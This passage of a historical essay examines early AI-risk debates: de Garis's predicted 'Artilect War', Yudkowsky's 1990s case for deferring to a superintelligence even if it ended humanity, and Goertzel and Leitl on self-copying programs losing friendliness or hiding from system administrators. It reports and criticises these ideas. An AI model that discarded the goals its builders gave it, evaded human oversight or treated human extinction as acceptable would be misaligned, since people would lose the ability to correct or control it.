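Commercial memory was nowhere near one bit per atom in 2020, but a delay would not weaken the argument much. The larger problem is that de Garis often wrote as if these figures measured intelligence, when they all measure switching speed. He knew the difference, and wrote that the best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to his figure for the brain but "far from being intelligent by human standards". He expected the missing design to come from neuroscience, and he pointed out that nature already assembles molecules into intelligent, conscious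 babies. That is good evidence that people could eventually build a mind like ours, but much weaker evidence that they could build one trillions of times better, because nobody knows how much the extra speed would improve ability.

De Garis also counted on quantum computers, which he described as performing 2ᴺ operations at once with N bits. His group claimed to have quantum algorithms that could test every possible circuit design at the same time. Sandberg replied on 27 August 2002 that scoring all the designs at once was probably easy, but that retrieving the best one would take "some trickery", and he asked where the publications were.

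### Why nobody would stop, and why the machines might kill

De Garis expected consumer demand to drive the early stages, as people bought household robots and replaced them every few years with cleverer ones, until artificial brains were the world's largest industry. Meanwhile, the United States and China would each be afraid to let the other develop better robot soldiers. This is one of the stronger parts of his case, since it doesn't require anyone to want artilects. However, it shows only that stopping would require sacrifices, not that it would be impossible.

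In his 1990 essay, de Garis explained why he didn't think builders could simply make artilects obedient. He accepted that people would build clever, obedient machines, but he did not count them as artilects. An artilect would experiment on itself, making random changes and keeping the ones that worked. No higher structure would judge the structures at the top of its design, so it would have no obvious standard for changing them. Living things have only survival as a standard, and de Garis thought artilects might end up with the same one. An artilect could lose any sympathy for people as it changed itself. If materials then ran short, the machines might decide to remove the "hungriest" of the inferior species. De Garis observed that people kill mosquitoes and cattle without qualms, and that an artilect might feel the same about killing people.

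The argument is weakest in its reliance on randomness, because a machine able to redesign itself could use its present aims to judge a proposed change, and reject any change that would make it care about something else. The comparison with mosquitoes also assumes that a large enough gap in intelligence produces indifference, although some people go to great trouble to protect animals far less intelligent than themselves. But de Garis thought artilects would probably leave for the stars, and he allowed that they might respect humans as their parents. He claimed only that nobody could be sure they wouldn't kill humans, which is hard to deny but doesn't show how large the risk is.

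### Cosmists, Terrans and the first strike

De Garis predicted that humanity would split over whether to take this risk. Cosmists, from "cosmos", would want to build artilects, and Terrans, from "terra", would want to prevent it. (Goertzel later used "Cosmism" for a broader outlook of his own.) De Garis's evidence was a vote he held after his lectures on whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe it out. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but usually 40 to 60 per cent did.

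People who choose to attend a lecture on godlike machines are not a representative sample of humanity, and raising a hand requires no commitment. De Garis also reported that most of his listeners were, like him, "highly ambivalent", which is weak support for his prediction of a war between two opposing sides.

A third group, the Cyborgs, would try to avoid the choice by adding artilect components to their brains. De Garis thought this would make matters worse. A component the size of a grain of sugar could in principle have trillions of times the brain's computing capacity, so if a mother added one to her baby's brain, only about a trillionth of the baby's mind would still think human thoughts. A Terran would think she had killed her baby and replaced it with an artilect. Terrans would hate the Cyborgs as much as the artilects, and would be more frightened because they couldn't easily tell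 a Cyborg from a human.

Terrans can't win a war once artilects exist, so they must strike before then, and they would think it right to kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. Cosmists can read the same arguments and will arm themselves. In the 2008 version, the conflict begins with political parties, escalates to arson and the assassination of company heads, and ends with Terrans seizing a world government and starting a purge.

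Abbott (2012), in *Transhumanism's Dark Side*, reports that the transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco was confident that Cosmists would not start such a war. That doesn't answer de Garis, whose Terrans attack first. A better objection is that the world government in his scenario makes the war less necessary. De Garis had argued that nations could not stop building because their rivals would continue. But a government powerful enough for Terrans to seize could ban the work everywhere and send inspectors, which is a far less destructive way to stop it than killing millions of people. He could reply that the industry would by then be too rich to ban, but he would need to show that it was too strong to regulate yet weak enough for Terrans to expect to destroy it.

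In 1990 de Garis had suggested that the Cosmists could prevent a war by moving to a distant planet and building their artilects there. He doubted that the Terrans would accept this, because the artilects might come back. By 2001 he was lying awake looking for a realistic way to avoid the war, and had not found one.

### The gigadeath estimate

De Garis uses "gigadeath" to mean deaths in the billions. He reached the figure by extending a graph of the numbers killed in major wars: 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Deaths rose 50- to 100-fold in the roughly 130 years between the first and last of these wars. The same growth over the next 130 years would give 2.5 to 10 billion deaths in about 2075.

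However, the curve depends on very few points and on which wars he chose. Historians usually put the Napoleonic dead at several million. If the first figure were 4 million and the last 75 million, the result would fall to about 1.4 billion. The graph also omits the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed some 20 million people or more in the mid-nineteenth century, as many as he gives for the First World War. His totals for all political killing in the twentieth century also vary, from about 200 million in the 2001 essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* to about 300 million in 2008.

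Even if the curve were perfect, the graph would give no reason to expect a war over artilects. De Garis called gigadeath the characteristic toll of any major war late in this century, so his estimate is about weapons. Nuclear weapons could already kill on that scale, as he noted in 1990. If a world war did break out over artilects, billions of deaths would be believable.

### The Cosmist case

De Garis asked his readers to imagine an alien who visits Earth three billion years ago and finds only bacteria. The alien alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into anything larger, which means there will be no animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. Most people would call that a terrible loss, even though the larger creatures that did evolve have eaten bacteria in enormous numbers. He argued that anyone who agrees should also think it a "cosmic tragedy" if humans freeze evolution at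 their own level. Humans live about 80 years on a small planet, while artilects could be immortal, could go anywhere in a universe with some trillion trillion stars, and might create things as far beyond us as the Ninth is beyond a bacterium. To a Cosmist, he wrote, one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion human beings. On that scale, a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a single artilect would outweigh everyone now alive.

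The number matches the ratio between the processing rates of a hand-held artilect and a brain, and de Garis offered no other support for it. Few people believe that someone who thinks twice as fast is worth two people. The bacteria are a poor stand-in for humans, since they had no plans and no children they loved. People can value the Ninth because they can hear it, whereas de Garis thought humans "too dumb" to recognise whatever artilects might produce. If he was right, a Cosmist can't know that artilects would produce anything of value. The story does make it hard to defend a permanent ban on minds greater than ours, but someone persuaded by it could still favour waiting until people knew how to build them safely.

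Moravec's case rested on machines inheriting human culture, but De Garis's did not require them to inherit anything. He compared an artilect talking to a human with a human talking to a rock. If artilects killed everyone and forgot them, they would not be heirs in Moravec's sense, but a Cosmist could still count the outcome a success. De Garis asked people to accept something much worse than Moravec did, and he was more candid about it. He thought humanity should have the chance to stop people like him, whereas Moravec expected reluctant people to get used to progress.

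### "Publicly I'm Terran"

For about ten years de Garis presented both sides without choosing, until friends accused him of hypocrisy for demanding a choice from everyone else. He chose in the 2001 draft, writing "publicly I'm Terran", because he was raising the alarm, but "Privately I'm Cosmist". Building something godlike filled him with religious awe. But his second wife's mother had died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz, and he was horrified that history might call him the "father of gigadeath". He was glad he would die peacefully in his bed, but feared the war would destroy his grandchildren.

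He kept building because he thought near-human AI was decades away. In the meantime, robots could take over dull and dangerous work, and when the machines began to look threatening, humanity could decide whether to go further. The weakness of this plan is that, by his own account, stopping becomes harder every year as industry and armies come to depend on the machines. His own research was helping to increase that dependence.

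Russell doubted that a man who truly feared human extinction would be planning a superior AI. In his profile *Hugo de Garis*, Goertzel admired de Garis's "visionary scientific work" but found his inner contradictions far worse than those of Bill Joy, the computer scientist who in 2000 had urged people to give up the most dangerous technologies.

### Reactions on the lists

On 4 October 2000 Eugene Leitl, an Extropians subscriber who wanted people to become uploads before AI overtook them, wrote that the artilect essays showed "the usual Moravecian form of mental derangement", which he summed up as "mind children uber alles". Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's new AI organisation, had teased Leitl by calling de Garis his favourite. Leitl denied this but granted that de Garis was working on the technologies most likely to succeed. He didn't consider the institute a great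 threat, partly because it had ruled out evolutionary methods, and wrote that the "real dangers" lay with researchers like de Garis, especially in military work. The label "Moravecian" doesn't quite fit de Garis, who thought artilects might kill people, but Leitl was responding more to his work than to his beliefs. Atkins had also pasted in an SL4 post by Goertzel about Goertzel's AI project, and Leitl proposed adding Goertzel to the same list of "Evil People" as de Garis.

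Others had already objected to having only two sides. In *Artilects & stuff*, den Otter (1999) reported finding a web page where people could join a Cosmist or a Terran team, both apparently headed by de Garis. He decided he was a Terran, "though it sounds a bit Luddite". Spike Jones asked which team suited someone who thought artilects very dangerous but impossible to stop forever, and so wanted responsible people to develop them carefully. "Probably the Grown-Ups Team," Yudkowsky answered on 14 September, saying its members thought AIs extremely dangerous but less so than humans. He also accused de Garis of imagining that the two camps would settle things by debate instead of war. This was wrong, since the passage den Otter had posted the day before predicted a war with billions of deaths.

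Den Otter then said he would prefer an uploading team. Yudkowsky replied that if an uploaded den Otter could keep any of his motives while becoming superintelligent, people could use the same method to build a reliably benevolent superintelligence. This is a fair challenge to the view that becoming an artilect must be safer than building one.

In June 2000 de Garis appeared in a short Discovery Channel film. Moss (2000), in *Hugo de Garis*, described its nuclear explosions, human skulls and shots of de Garis looking serious beside his machine. Yudkowsky (2000) suspected that de Garis and Joy enjoyed "acting concerned" for the cameras, and saw no sign that either cared about preventing the disasters he predicted. Sandberg credited de Garis with thinking ahead about how AI would affect philosophy and politics. Moss thought even this too generous, and asked when another person's greater ability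 becomes a legitimate reason to feel threatened. Atkins wanted to discuss how much of the risk from AI people could manage, and how that risk compared with the risk of not building it.

Sandberg made the most damaging criticism in January 2001, when he wrote that de Garis was promoting a "simplistic YES!/NEVER! shouting match" that could bring about the war he predicted. That war depends on each camp expecting the other to attack, and de Garis was telling both to expect it.

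### What became of the forecast

De Garis's CAM-Brain project failed, and Starlab, the Brussels laboratory he had moved to in 2000, went bankrupt in 2001. In August 2002 Sandberg noticed that the Discovery Channel was still portraying de Garis as Dr Frankenstein. Colin Hales, who had corresponded with de Garis about AI safety, suspected that he treated evolution as a "silver bullet" and had missed some basic structure in the brain. De Garis moved to Utah State University and then to China, where in 2008 he began a four-year project, funded by a grant of 3 million yuan, to build a brain from 15,000 evolved modules. He retired in 2010.

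The language models of the 2020s owed little to de Garis's methods. Their builders mostly adjusted the connections in neural networks step by step instead of evolving circuits, and they did not first work out how the brain produces intelligence. The talking robots he had imagined in millions of homes by about 2011 did not arrive. The rivalry between the United States and China that he described has become a standard argument against slowing AI down. His two camps are harder to find. Many people want AI stopped or slowed, but the leading AI companies promise to benefit humanity, and very few people say openly that they would accept human extinction to build a god.

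De Garis expects the war in the second half of the century, so it is too early to call his prediction false. He adjusted the details over the years. In 2001 he dismissed the Cyborg option as naive, but by 2008 he treated the Cyborgs as a separate camp. He continued to predict billions of deaths, and a later interview page, Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, repeats the same forecast with the same dates. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, a notice for a more recent 90-minute interview, still introduces him as the man who coined the term "Artilect War".

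## Superintelligence as the judge of what is right: Yudkowsky from 1996 to 1999

Moravec asked people to make way for machines because the machines would be their children, and de Garis wanted to build artilects because they would be far greater than people. In the late 1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list that nobody yet knew what was right, but that a superintelligence probably would. He concluded that people should build one as fast as they could and accept its judgment, even if it judged that humanity should end.

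By this reasoning, humanity's successor only has to know the truth about morality, so a superintelligence built by aliens would do just as well as humanity's own offspring. Yudkowsky's view also leaves humanity's fate open, since the judge might decide that people should carry on.

### The Interim Meaning of Life

Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the list on 18 November 1996, in a post called *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He wanted to show that people could not comprehend beings smarter than themselves, and that discussing life after the Singularity was futile. The essay included what he called the Interim Meaning of Life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

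Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky's much later book against building superintelligence, quotes longer and bolder versions of the idea. In one passage, which the reviewer took from a book by Damien Broderick, Yudkowsky says that people's sole responsibility is to produce something smarter than themselves, and that "any problems beyond that are not ours to solve". In another, he calls reaching the Singularity "the temporary definition of Good". These passages are hard to date. A reader commenting on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a LessWrong post, could find no copy of the essay older than one updated in 2000. Only the short version in the announcement is certainly from 1996.

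Yudkowsky explained his reasoning on 3 December 1996, in reply to a subscriber who went by the name Twirlip. He started from the idea that goals depend on other goals. A man crosses a room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow his nose, and blows his nose to stop an itch. If a tissue is already within reach, he has no reason to cross the room. Yudkowsky thought that most human goals lead back to something that evolution or upbringing put there, and that nothing justifies those starting points. He defined the Meaning of Life as a goal that justifies itself, much as a First Cause would need no earlier cause. He thought that such a goal would not depend on who was considering it, and that any mind that questioned all its goals would begin to look for it. He had failed to find it himself, so he settled for creating a mind that could. He expected a "Power", a word for superintelligences from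 Vinge's fiction, to follow the same logic.

Yudkowsky concluded that the Powers would be ethical and would not kill people. He warned against building in anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, because a fixed rule might stop a Power from acting on what it discovered. He thought the Powers would know if human lives had objective meaning, and if they had none, he did not care, "ethically speaking", whether people ended up "ground up for spare atoms".

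Defining a self-justifying goal doesn't show that one exists. A chain of reasons may stop at something a creature happens to want. Twirlip had made a similar point by asking whose life was supposed to have a meaning. To Twirlip, the meaning of a chicken's life was to provide food. Yudkowsky answered that even if the Meaning of Life turned out to be an experience such as pleasure, whatever made it good for one mind would make it good for every mind. That follows if something does make the experience good, but there may be only the separate purposes of chickens and the people who eat them, with no further purpose for a Power to discover.

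### Ethical Powers that might not spare anyone

By 1998 Yudkowsky still expected the Powers to be ethical, but he no longer expected this to save anybody. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), posted on 7 September, he said he had got "large chunks" of his earlier essay wrong. He had assumed that ethical Powers would turn him into one of themselves, then noticed how well this belief suited his wishes. He now accepted that the Powers might take people apart even if people were no threat to them, because "simple efficiency may require it", and that the reward for his years of work might be a painful death for himself, those he loved and everyone else.

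Yudkowsky thought a good philosophy should sometimes contradict the person who holds it. That is a sensible precaution against wishful thinking, but being horrible doesn't make a conclusion more likely to be true. He also argued that every earlier generation had died, that humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years, and that it might not be so terrible for humanity to die "giving birth to something greater". Few people would accept this reasoning from a doctor who let a child die because she would be dead in ninety years anyway. People care a great deal about when they die and whether anyone asked them.

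*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) gives a more technical account, in which humanity's fate depends on three questions. Would superintelligences still need matter and energy? Would they consider humans valuable? If so, would they upgrade people by force? If they needed atoms and saw no value in humans, everyone would die. If they needed atoms but did value humans, people would either become superintelligent or stay human forever, whichever was more efficient. Superintelligences that valued humans and were willing to use force would upgrade everyone, while more patient ones would let people live in a simulated world until they grew up. If they neither needed the atoms nor cared about people, they would probably leave people alone or give them whatever they wanted. Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and said he had no idea of the answers and did not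 need to know them.

Yudkowsky was much more confident that a superintelligence would not keep goals that its builders had merely chosen for it. "Truths are more stable under superintelligence than lies," he wrote, and he regarded moral questions as questions of truth. He argued that a seed AI rewrites itself many times, and that if it loses an unjustified goal along the way, it cannot recover that goal by reasoning, as it could a justified one. He put the chance at 85 per cent that, at least for AIs that humans could design, justified goals are certain to win beyond some point. He thought people who expected their future selves to go on enjoying chocolate were engaging in wishful thinking. He considered it only "very slightly plausible" that a superintelligence would pursue goals people had programmed into it, and he warned that nobody should try it.

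This argument works if morality resembles arithmetic. A mind that forgot the product of seven and eight could work it out again. The dispute was over whether a mind with no goals could also work out again that suffering is bad. The argument also assumes that the AI is careless with its aims, although it could use them to judge each revision, as de Garis's artilect could.

### The argument from moral uncertainty

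Yudkowsky had never claimed to be sure that anything was objectively right. *Singularity Analysis* gives a "moderate probability" that a superintelligence would find that no goal had any value and would stop acting. He needed an argument that did not depend on such certainty, and he gave it most clearly on 23 February 1999, in an exchange with Bostrom about controlling the goals of posthumans.

Bostrom had said that a being does not want to change its fundamental values, the things it wants for their own sake. He compared such a being to Yudkowsky, who he said was not trying to abolish his own survival instinct just because it came from evolution. Yudkowsky replied that he was trying to do exactly that. He argued that the instinct had evolved because it helped his ancestors reproduce, so it was unlikely to match the right thing to do, if there was one. He also argued that morality was "not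 known to be arbitrary", and that this was enough to give a mind goals.

Yudkowsky described desirability as a landscape in which the height of each point shows how good an outcome would be. If a mind were certain that no outcome was better than any other, the landscape would be flat, and the mind could go in any direction without making a mistake. A mind that is unsure whether some outcomes are better has to average over all the possibilities, and the average is not flat because, for example, joy is more likely to be good than pain is. He also claimed that higher intelligence was more likely to lead to the best future.

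Invented numbers make the argument easier to follow. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that something is objectively right, and that achieving it would be worth 20 units. Suppose a superintelligence would have an 80 per cent chance of finding and achieving it, and people left to themselves a 30 per cent chance. If morality is objective, building the superintelligence brings an expected gain of (0.8 − 0.3) × 20, or 10 units. If morality is not objective, Yudkowsky counted every outcome as zero. The expected gain from building it is therefore:

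0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

If the chance of objective morality were only 1 per cent, the gain would fall to 0.1, but it stays positive for any chance above zero. Someone who accepts this argument should act as though morality is objective, even if they think it probably isn't. The argument also explains why Yudkowsky could say in 1998 that the possibility of a meaningless life "cancels out" when deciding where to put one's effort, and why his dedication to the Singularity hardly changed as the probability of the bad outcomes varied between 0 and 90 per cent.

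The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which a person who doubts that God exists bets on God because they would lose little if they were wrong. But people who bet on a machine that might kill everyone could lose a great deal.

### What the zero leaves out

The result depends on counting everything as zero if morality is not objective. In that case people would still love their children, dislike pain and want to go on living. Suppose they would regard their own destruction as a loss of 5 units, and that the superintelligence would destroy them. The calculation becomes:

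0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5

Now people should not build it. With a 10 per cent chance of objective morality and a gain of 10 if it exists, a loss of about 1.1 if it doesn't is enough to cancel the expected gain. Unless objective morality is fairly likely, giving almost any weight to what people care about reverses the conclusion.

Yudkowsky could reply that the 10 measures real value, while the 5 measures only what people happen to want. He would have a point, since there is no obvious way to convert one into the other. But if the two can't be compared, the sum gives no reason to ignore what people want. And if nothing is objectively right, it can't be wrong for people to protect what they love, and nothing requires them to count their wishes as zero.

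He himself later stopped counting them as zero. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out what united the Singularitarians, and he revised it until April 2001. One passage, probably written after 1999 because it mentions Friendly AI, discusses "Apotheosis", a future of endless growth for every human being. He wrote that if there was no objective morality, this was "definitely the meaning that I'd currently choose". He now preferred one outcome to another even in a world without objective morality, so that possibility no longer cancelled out. In such a world, a superintelligence that destroyed humanity would destroy the future he had chosen.

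The estimate of what people would gain if morality is objective is also shaky. An unknown morality might condemn the bet itself, for example by forbidding anyone to gamble with other people's lives without their consent. A programmer who launched a possibly lethal superintelligence would then have done something terrible before the machine began its search for what is right. Yudkowsky would have to show that moralities favouring the launch are more likely than moralities forbidding it. He had little evidence except the example of joy and pain, which is hard to reconcile with what he said about his survival instinct. People evolved to feel joy and pain for much the same reason that they evolved to want to survive. If evolved feelings are no evidence of what is right, it is hard to see why the pleasantness of joy should count. If they are some evidence, the wish to live deserves some weight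 too.

The argument still has some merit, because people who are unsure about morality have a reason to want better minds working on it and to keep their options open until those minds have made some progress. But keeping options open is a reason to avoid extinction, which nobody can undo if the judge turns out to have been mistaken.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

The bet also relies on the superintelligence acting on what it finds. Yudkowsky treated knowing and wanting as almost the same step. In February 1999 he compared choice to a heat engine, which needs a difference in temperature to run. He thought a mind needs only a difference in desirability, and that even a slight probability that one outcome is better creates that difference. He claimed to have a formal result that any goal system using a certain kind of probabilistic logic would produce goals this way, whatever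 goals it started with, but he left the derivation out of the post.

He developed the idea in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999), where he wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is to "become or create our successors". In a passage that an admirer later quoted in the LessWrong post *Real meaning of life has been found*, he asked whether an AI with a blank goal system could reason its way to any goals, and answered yes. One reader of the post objected: "If it has no goals, why is it even carrying out that calculation?" The reader added that if the AI did have a goal, learning of a different one would give it no reason to switch.

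If a machine that only forecasts the weather somehow learned beyond doubt that cruelty is wrong, it would still do nothing about cruelty, because no part of it turns "this is wrong" into "I should prevent this". Most people have something that does this, although they often do things they believe to be wrong. The builders of an AI would have to put it in. Yudkowsky's blank slate therefore needs at least one built-in instruction, to find out what is right and then do it. That may be a good design, but it is a goal that people have chosen for the machine, and he expected a superintelligence to discard such goals unless it could justify them. If he replies that this one would survive because it is rational, he is again assuming that reason alone can move a mind to act.

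Yudkowsky ended the February post by asking Bostrom to leave out any safeguards against an AI's changing its goals, since on Bostrom's view they would make no difference. They might still matter, because an unfinished AI could lose a goal through a programming error rather than through reasoning. Yudkowsky used the same either/or argument in a post of 6 September 2000. He wrote that if there was no objective morality, an AI's existential questions would have no answers and so should cause no trouble, while if there was one, the programmers' initial suggestions "will get junked anyway".

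### Objections in 1998

Some critics doubted that so wise a judge would exist, or that people would have to accept its judgment. *Singularity Analysis* partly answered a colloquium on Vinge's idea, where Max More had written that he fully expected human-level AI but doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superintelligent minds. Yudkowsky conceded more than once that More could be right. He thought an AI was more likely to get stuck below the human level and then pass it quickly, and that it could stay stuck for ten years at most. If More was right, people would spend a long time with machines clever enough to be dangerous but with no special claim to know what was good, and the argument for deferring to a superintelligence would not yet apply.

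Damien Sullivan, another participant, held that a human brain can in principle follow any process a computer can carry out, even if it needs a sharp pencil and a great deal of paper. Yudkowsky called this "flat wrong". He argued that a process might need a quintillion (10¹⁸) internal states, while the brain has only about 10¹⁴ synapses. A person could copy out each step without grasping the whole, just as a dog could learn to push symbols around without understanding them. Yudkowsky's argument is the stronger one, but it makes his own proposal harder to accept. If a superintelligence concluded that humanity should die, for reasons too complex for a human brain to grasp, no human could check those reasons or tell whether the machine had found the truth, made a mistake or lied.

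The dispute became more personal in December 1998. Yudkowsky had told the list that he never proposed to exterminate humanity himself. He was only willing to accept that extermination might be ethically correct, and to defer to superintelligence on the question even if he knew the answer would be death. He argued that humans had a dismal record of deciding when ends justify means, so such decisions should be "the sole province of superintelligence".

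On 6 December another subscriber tested the idea with the example of the Borg, the half-mechanical species in *Star Trek* that absorbs everyone it meets into a single collective in pursuit of what it calls "Perfection". The subscriber granted that evolution and surroundings had shaped his ethics arbitrarily, and that a more advanced species might have an ethics that completely contradicted his. The Borg have better technology than humans and are closer to the Singularity. The subscriber asked whether Yudkowsky would carry on as he was or join the Borg if they arrived that day, and why.

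The subscriber's own answer was to refuse. He was more certain of his own awareness than of any reasoning about the Singularity, so it seemed illogical to give up the surer thing for the less sure one, and he would rather become superintelligent on his own terms. Yudkowsky had already answered part of this by separating certainty from desire. He was more certain that the Second World War had happened than that superintelligence was possible, but he knew which of them he preferred. He put the chance of a Singularity at between 30 and 80 per cent and said he would want it even at 30. He also gave a 98 per cent probability that the Singularity was good, but only 40 per cent that human awareness was. Taken together, those figures mean that he thought it at least 58 per cent likely that the Singularity was good and human awareness was not. (They must assume that something is good, since otherwise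 he could not have given "life is meaningless" a moderate probability.)

Yudkowsky was right that being sure of something doesn't make it valuable, but the question about the Borg is harder to dismiss. He could reply that the Borg are advanced only in technology, and that a real superintelligence would have questioned their obsession with absorbing people. But someone watching the ships arrive would have to judge whether these superior beings had questioned their goals well enough, using the same human moral judgment that Yudkowsky considered too unreliable for such matters. Leaving the decision to a superintelligence doesn't avoid this problem, because people must first decide to build it and obey it, and their dismal record applies to that decision too.

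In 2001 Wired quoted Yudkowsky as placing his allegiance to the Singularity before humanity, and as siding with "Them" over "Us" if he had to choose. The essay behind these lines is hard to identify, but they fit his 1998 writing much better than his 2001 work on Friendly AI. Even for 1998, "Them" is slightly misleading, because he would have sided with whatever was right and expected the machines to know what that was. He did not think they deserved loyalty for their own sake.

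### Dying for something better

In *The Singularitarian Principles* Yudkowsky turned deference into a rule for a movement. He wrote of the "sovereignty of intelligence", and argued that anyone who engages in philosophy already accepts it. He reasoned that a Neanderthal could not have followed a philosophical argument made today, and that the person making it would have got the answer wrong a few years earlier, so there are probably further arguments that nobody alive can yet understand. This is a good reason for humility, but Yudkowsky was asking people to accept in advance a verdict they might never understand, whereas people in the past changed their minds because they came to understand a better argument. He suggested that if superintelligences did break people up for atoms, people made intelligent enough to understand the issue might agree and commit suicide.

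He even discussed a "Shiva-Singularity", named after the Hindu god of destruction, in which everyone knows for certain that any superintelligence will exterminate humanity. He thought this might still be a goal for all of humanity to share, because dying to create something better seemed "significantly less pointless" than dying of old age or in a war fought with nanotechnology. He much preferred Apotheosis, and he wanted to reach it quickly because about 150,000 people were dying every day and all four of his grandparents were still alive. He also thought that somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that only the superintelligence could have a conscience. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technology and resources the project would need and proposed an institution to carry it out. The Singularity Institute followed in July 2000.

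Singularitarians had to be willing to share whatever fate they expected for everyone else. Someone who believed that the Singularity would kill humanity could belong, but only if he believed that it would kill him too. This ruled out anyone who planned to become the first upload and leave everyone else behind, and it made Yudkowsky's willingness to die sincere. But his willingness to die did not give him the right to bring about other people's deaths without their consent, and nearly all of them had never heard of the Singularity.

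## Goertzel on SL4: growth and joy as values wider than human survival

Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to find out what was right. Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician who was trying to build a thinking machine, doubted that reason alone could settle that question for anyone. He thought people have to choose their deepest values before they can reason from them, and he eventually chose joy, growth and choice. He also valued human survival, but did not put it first.

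Goertzel founded Webmind, which developed AI software for the Internet, and after it closed in 2001 he started Novamente to develop a successor. He also became Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, according to the biographical page *Ben Goertzel*. Some years earlier, Leitl had nominated him for the "Evil People" list in a message to one of the institute's directors.

### Programs that grow up serving people

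In the autumn of 2000 an SL4 member asked Goertzel whether he worried about runaway AI. Goertzel replied on 1 October that he had no great fear of AI turning evil from its own motives, and worried more about evil people using it. He argued that internet programs would succeed by being useful to people and would not grow up among predators and prey, so they would have no inbuilt urge to attack anyone. He admitted he did not know what their psychology would be like once they stopped being mainly servants.

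He added a long extract from his forthcoming book, *Creating Internet Intelligence*, about a society of "Webminds", programs with goals of their own. A programmer can make a Webmind compassionate by making its happiness rise when it senses that those it deals with are happy. With no other motive, Webminds would become "a community of morons" babbling pleasant nonsense. Goertzel therefore had them enjoy creating patterns and satisfying users as well, and pay each other for intelligent answers. Simulations at his company suggested that, with these additions, compassion made the community more intelligent, but nobody had yet built a large network of Webminds to test this.

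If somebody releases a selfish Webmind, it can exploit the others and "make itself king". Other people see that selfishness works and release more selfish Webminds, until the compassionate society dissolves. Goertzel considered a global authority that would admit only compassionate programs, but thought it would never work because nobody owns the Internet. The remaining option was ostracism, in which compassionate Webminds would refuse to deal with selfish ones, even when this hurt them in the short term. But they would have to recognise selfishness from outward signs, which selfish programs would learn to hide and some harmless ones would show by accident. Rival groups might form, each judging the other bad by its own test. Goertzel doubted that they would go to war, because Webminds could change themselves much faster than people can.

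Most of this concerns how Webminds would treat each other. People appear mainly as users to satisfy, and nothing in the extract explains why Webminds would keep wanting to satisfy them. Goertzel also expected the programs to compete for resources and to evolve an instinct to look after their young. If selection can give them that instinct, it can also give them less welcome ones, which makes his reassurance about predators and prey much weaker.

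### Leitl's answer

Brian Atkins forwarded the post to the Extropians list, predicting that it would give Leitl severe indigestion. On 4 October Leitl answered it almost line by line. His fears were the opposite of Goertzel's. "You can't use a god," he wrote, arguing that evil people could no more use a superintelligence than a deer mouse under a bush could use a person.

He also disputed Goertzel's picture of the Internet as a sheltered place to grow up. He said it was a jungle to anyone who worked in system security. A program that had begun to improve itself would have to survive system administrators trying to find it and take away its hardware. Those conditions would favour stealth, cunning and efficient use of computing power, and being useful to its former masters would be its lowest priority. This is a strong reply because it accepts Goertzel's premise that surroundings shape motives,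 but it assumes that the program is already a fugitive. A Webmind that did its customers' work and paid for its computer time would have no reason to hide, though it would share the network with any that did.

Leitl was more hopeful than Goertzel about selfishness among intelligent minds. Goertzel thought cleverer programs would be better at both spotting goodness and deceiving each other, so intelligence would not make a society much better. Leitl expected rational, selfish players to work out increasingly benign ways to cooperate. But he saw no reason to think that intelligent players would come to dominate the network, and he doubted that a program could safely rewrite its own mind without an outside authority to judge the result.

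Goertzel had asked how likely it was that AI agents would spend their time exchanging encrypted messages about how to make humanity obsolete sooner. Leitl thought they would improve themselves instead, making biology obsolete "as a side effect". Within four months Goertzel was predicting something similar.

### Friendliness as number 5,347 on the list

Goertzel (2001) kept copies of his messages to the list in *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, an online journal. On 24 January 2001 a correspondent asked whether his AI might lose interest in humans. "Well, sure. Potentially," he replied, adding that he sometimes lost interest in humans himself. The correspondent told him he was talking about the end of the human race. Goertzel answered that this did not necessarily follow, since the arrival of humans had not ended the other primates. That is true, but every other species of great ape is now endangered,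 largely because of people who bear them no ill will.

Goertzel said that he most valued humanity's intelligence, love, compassion and creativity, and that none of these needs a human body. "I don't see human-ness itself as a virtue," he wrote. He said AI might make human life happier or worse, or might cause it "to dwindle and be replaced" by something generally accepted as better, but he did not say whose acceptance would count.

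Four days later he put the case to Yudkowsky, who was by then working on Friendly AI, meaning AI whose actions benefit people on the whole. Goertzel agreed that machines would probably be free of human jealousy and aggression. But he expected them to become indifferent to people, because they would find each other more interesting, and friendliness to humans might end up as "number 5,347 on their priority list". He also expected AIs to compete for finite computing resources, even if they all wanted to create knowledge and disagreed only about how. In his experiments with genetic algorithms, which evolve solutions to a problem, evolution had ended up in the same few places almost regardless of where it started. He suspected that indifference to humans was one such end point for AIs.

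Yudkowsky objected that evolution needs copying with errors, and he saw no clear reason for a Friendly AI to copy itself or to let its friendliness change in the copies. Goertzel answered with an imaginary AI #74, which thinks of a change that might make it smarter but can't predict the effects, so it makes an altered clone to find out. He accepted that the first self-copying AIs would probably want friendly offspring, but doubted that this would still be true 99 generations later.

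The risk of losing friendliness accumulates over generations. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each generation has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its parent's friendliness, and a line that loses it never regains it. The chance that friendliness lasts through 99 generations is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37 per cent. To raise that to 99 per cent, the risk of failure must fall to about one in 10,000 per generation. Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that a mind which cared about people would take precautions against this, and could isolate the clone and test it first. But the clone may be cleverer than the mind testing it, and neither side in the exchange showed that such a test would be reliable.

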